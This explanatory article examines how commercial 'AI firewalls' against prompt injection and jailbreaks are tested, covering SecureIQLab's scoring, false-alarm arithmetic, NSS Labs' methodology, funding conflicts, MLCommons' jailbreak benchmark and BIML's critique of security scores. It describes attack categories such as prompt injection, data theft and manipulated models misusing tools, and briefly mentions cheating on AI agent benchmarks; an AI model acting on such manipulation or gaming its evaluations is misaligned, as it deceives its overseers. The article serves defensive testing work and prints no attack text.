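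### What a score of 75% can mean

SecureIQLab scores each attack on two questions: did the firewall block it, and did it record it?

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocked and recorded | 100% |
| Blocked but not recorded | 75% |
| Recorded but not blocked | 25% |
| Neither | 0% |

SecureIQLab deducts points for silent blocking because a security team can't investigate an attack it doesn't know about. A record of blocked attacks also helps the team notice someone who keeps trying and might eventually succeed.

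But combining the two questions makes the total hard to interpret. A firewall that blocks every attack and records none scores 75%. So does one that records every attack but lets a third of them through:

(2/3 × 100%) + (1/3 × 25%) = 75%

A buyer who mainly wants to prevent data theft would much prefer the first. SecureIQLab says it will document passed, partly successful and failed tests. If it gives the counts for each result, readers could tell these products apart.

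The plan also doesn't mention running the attacks without a firewall to see how many the model refuses on its own. If the model refused an attack that the firewall had missed, a tester might wrongly record the attack as blocked without an alert and give the firewall 75%.

The four results apply to attacks, and the plan gives no rule for scoring false alarms. If all 32 scenarios counted equally and a false alarm scored zero, a firewall that blocked and recorded every message, harmless or not, would get 24/32, or 75%, despite being useless. Reporting false alarms separately would avoid this problem.

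### The closest published results

SecureIQLab planned to publish its results on 20 July 2026, in time for the Black Hat security conference in August, according to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). The results do not seem to have appeared.

The closest results come from SecureIQLab's test of 12 cloud services that protect websites and APIs, which included some attacks on language models. SecureIQLab reports that nine of the 12 products scored 100% against prompt injection, while the lowest scored 35%. The average score for catching unsafe model output was 99.4%. These high scores could mean the products are good or the attacks were easy. SecureIQLab didn't specify in its announcement how many of its 1,608 attacks were prompt injections, or whether it adapted them to each product.

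False alarms varied more. SecureIQLab sent each product 1,452 ordinary harmless requests. Four products flagged none of them, the median product flagged nine (0.6%), and the worst flagged 275 (18.9%).

SecureIQLab scored harmless messages to language models separately, but used only 35 such messages. Even if a product flagged none of the 35, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/35)). At that rate, a product handling 100,000 harmless messages a day would raise about 8,000 false alarms daily.

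### Ten false alarms for every attack

Even a low false-alarm rate can cause a lot of work because most messages are harmless. If *a* is the share of messages that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks a filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, then

false alarms per caught attack = *f* × (1 − *a*) / (*d* × *a*)

Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. In 100,000 messages, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag 999 harmless messages, or about ten false alarms for each real attack. The next table uses the same attacks and catch rate but different false-alarm rates. The 0.6% and 18.9% rates are the median and worst results from SecureIQLab's website test, so they only illustrate what might happen with a language model.

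| Harmless messages flagged | False alarms per 100,000 messages | False alarms per caught attack | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 | 49% |
| 0.6% | 619 | 7 | 13% |
| 1% | 999 | 11 | 9% |
| 18.9% | 18,881 | 199 | 0.5% |

If nine in ten alerts are wrong, security staff may start to ignore them. If the firewall blocks messages automatically, false alarms cause users' legitimate requests to fail.

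A laboratory test can hide this problem. SecureIQLab's website test had slightly more attacks than harmless requests. With that mix, 99% of the example filter's alerts would be right, compared with 9% in live traffic. SecureIQLab publishes each product's precision (the share of alerts that are right), but buyers need to recalculate it for their own traffic.

The false-alarm rate depends on which harmless messages the tester chooses, but not on the share of attacks. SecureIQLab designed its eight AI scenarios to resemble attacks, so a firewall would probably raise false alarms more often on them than on everyday messages.

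### NSS Labs' programme

NSS Labs calls these products AI Protection Systems and defines them as controls that operate outside the model. In March, it planned to test them in seven areas, but the methodology it released on 28 April has eight, including prompt injection, data theft, and how well a product works with different models. NSS Labs also tests misuse of an agent's tools as a separate area, while SecureIQLab has one scenario for unsafe actions by a manipulated model and leaves out products designed only for agents.

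NSS Labs says it will use hundreds of thousands of attack variations, but variations on the same technique tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose it ran 200,000 attacks, made up of 2,000 variations on each of 100 techniques, and results within each technique had the same 0.1 correlation as in Kaur's example. They would provide about as much information as 1,000 independent attacks:

200,000 / (1 + 1,999 × 0.1) ≈ 995

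This is still a large test, but the number of different techniques matters much more than the number of variations.

NSS Labs does not show sellers all of its test cases in advance, which makes it harder to prepare a product for them. It tests each product only on the features its seller has publicly documented, and does not intend to name a single winner. This is fair to specialised products, but two products may face different tests, so their overall scores may not be comparable. NSS Labs does not seem to have published any results for AI firewalls.

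### Who pays for the tests

SecureIQLab says that it pays for its AI firewall test itself and that sellers have no influence on the scores. It makes some of its money afterwards by charging sellers for the right to use their results in marketing. After an earlier firewall test, it also offered them reprints and badge licences. Sellers with good scores have more reason to buy these, so a test that every product failed would probably bring in less money.

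SecureIQLab published scores from 36.3% to 98.5% in its test of 12 cloud network firewalls. This range suggests that it doesn't give every product a good score, though it can't rule out a test that is too easy overall.

At the end of the process, sellers see their preliminary scores and have two weeks to dispute them. Until the dispute stage ends, a seller can also ask to opt out, but only if its product is outside the test's scope or not generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publishing the results would not serve the public interest. SecureIQLab would then list the product as "Tested, not published", so readers would know that a result was missing.

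AMTSO, an association that sets standards for testing security products, requires testers to announce public tests, treat products fairly, and disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. These rules make a test fairer but don't ensure that the attacks are strong.

NSS Labs doesn't seem to have said publicly who funds its AI firewall test. Its lead partner is Keysight, which helps build the test environment. NSS Labs also wrote two white papers on AI security with help from Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft, which all sell filters of this kind. This doesn't show that they influenced the test, but NSS Labs could reassure buyers by publishing its funding sources.

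Buyers often see test results only in advertisements. F5 (2026) promotes a SecureIQLab evaluation in which adding F5's AI Guardrails raised "LLM security effectiveness" from 19% to 97%. The comparison with and without the filter is useful, but F5's summary omits the false-alarm rate, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored higher. Palo Alto Networks' *99.07% vault vs. 64.55% screen door* advertises a score of 99.07% in SecureIQLab's cloud firewall test, although SecureIQLab's announcement gave the highest score as 98.5%. It isn't clear why the two figures differ.

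### MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark

The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, is an alternative to commercial tests. It isn't neutral in every respect, because the consortium's members include companies that make AI models. It also isn't designed to compare firewalls.

The benchmark's main measure, the Resilience Gap, compares a system's safety with and without jailbreaks. If a system answered safely 95% of the time when asked plainly and 75% of the time when the same requests came inside jailbreaks, the gap would be 20 percentage points. This separates the effect of the jailbreak from the system's ordinary behaviour. But a system that answered safely 60% of the time in both cases would have a gap of zero, so readers need the underlying rates as well.

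MLCommons publishes practice prompts for AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, but keeps the official test prompts secret. Automated graders decide whether each answer is safe. Because the official prompts are secret, outsiders can't check every prompt and answer for grading errors.

Firewall testers could use a paired design, sending each attack and each harmless request to a model both with and without the firewall. Comparing the results would show how many attacks the firewall stopped and how many ordinary tasks it disrupted.

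### The case against a security score

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research organisation in Virginia, objects to treating any benchmark score as a security rating. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks often measure narrow performance, and that publishing a benchmark can contaminate it. It also distinguishes a model that is good at security tasks, such as finding flaws in code, from a model that is itself secure.

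Gary McGraw, one of the paper's four authors, compares benchmarks to the penetration tests of the late 1990s, in which companies hired people to break into their software. He calls such a test a "badness-ometer" whose best possible reading is "who knows?" Herley made much the same point about security claims in general.

BIML also cites the Berkeley team's success in cheating on benchmarks for AI agents. That is weaker evidence against firewall tests, because a firewall that only filters messages normally has no access to the tester's scoring software.

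BIML recommends using benchmarks only to compare models on specific tasks. It wants organisations to work out which security activities reliably reduce risk, and researchers to study what happens inside models instead of only testing them from outside. It also advises organisations to control where their training data comes from. Its precedent is the Building Security In Maturity Model, which assesses the processes companies use to secure their software.

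BIML says it has no commercial stake in the AI systems it evaluates. It relies on donors, including the investment firm Ballistic Ventures. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the paper a "good report" in *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026), but he only reprinted its summary and added no evidence.

Other critics of benchmarks are more hopeful about fixing them. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found serious shortcomings, but argued that better measures of probability and established risk management methods could improve the benchmarks.

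The testers' best reply is that companies are already buying AI firewalls and need some way to choose between them. SecureIQLab says that sellers previously based their claims on their own tests. An independent test that treats every product equally is better, even if no score can prove that a product is secure. SecureIQLab states that its results are not a "rating", which seems to concede BIML's main point. But in its website test it sorted products into tiers such as "Leader" and "Contender" and awarded badges, which many buyers will treat as ratings.

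SecureIQLab (2026) also has an answer to the complaint that fixed tests go out of date. It says its testing platform uses AI agents to generate and adapt attacks. If the agents adapt to each product's defences, they would address the main weakness of static tests. SecureIQLab could keep the comparison fair by giving the agents the same budget and information for every product.

Researchers would still need tests like these under BIML's alternative. To find out which security activities reduce risk, they have to compare how often attacks succeed against organisations that carry out those activities and organisations that don't. Records of real attacks would help, but organisations don't notice every attack, so researchers would probably need controlled tests as well.
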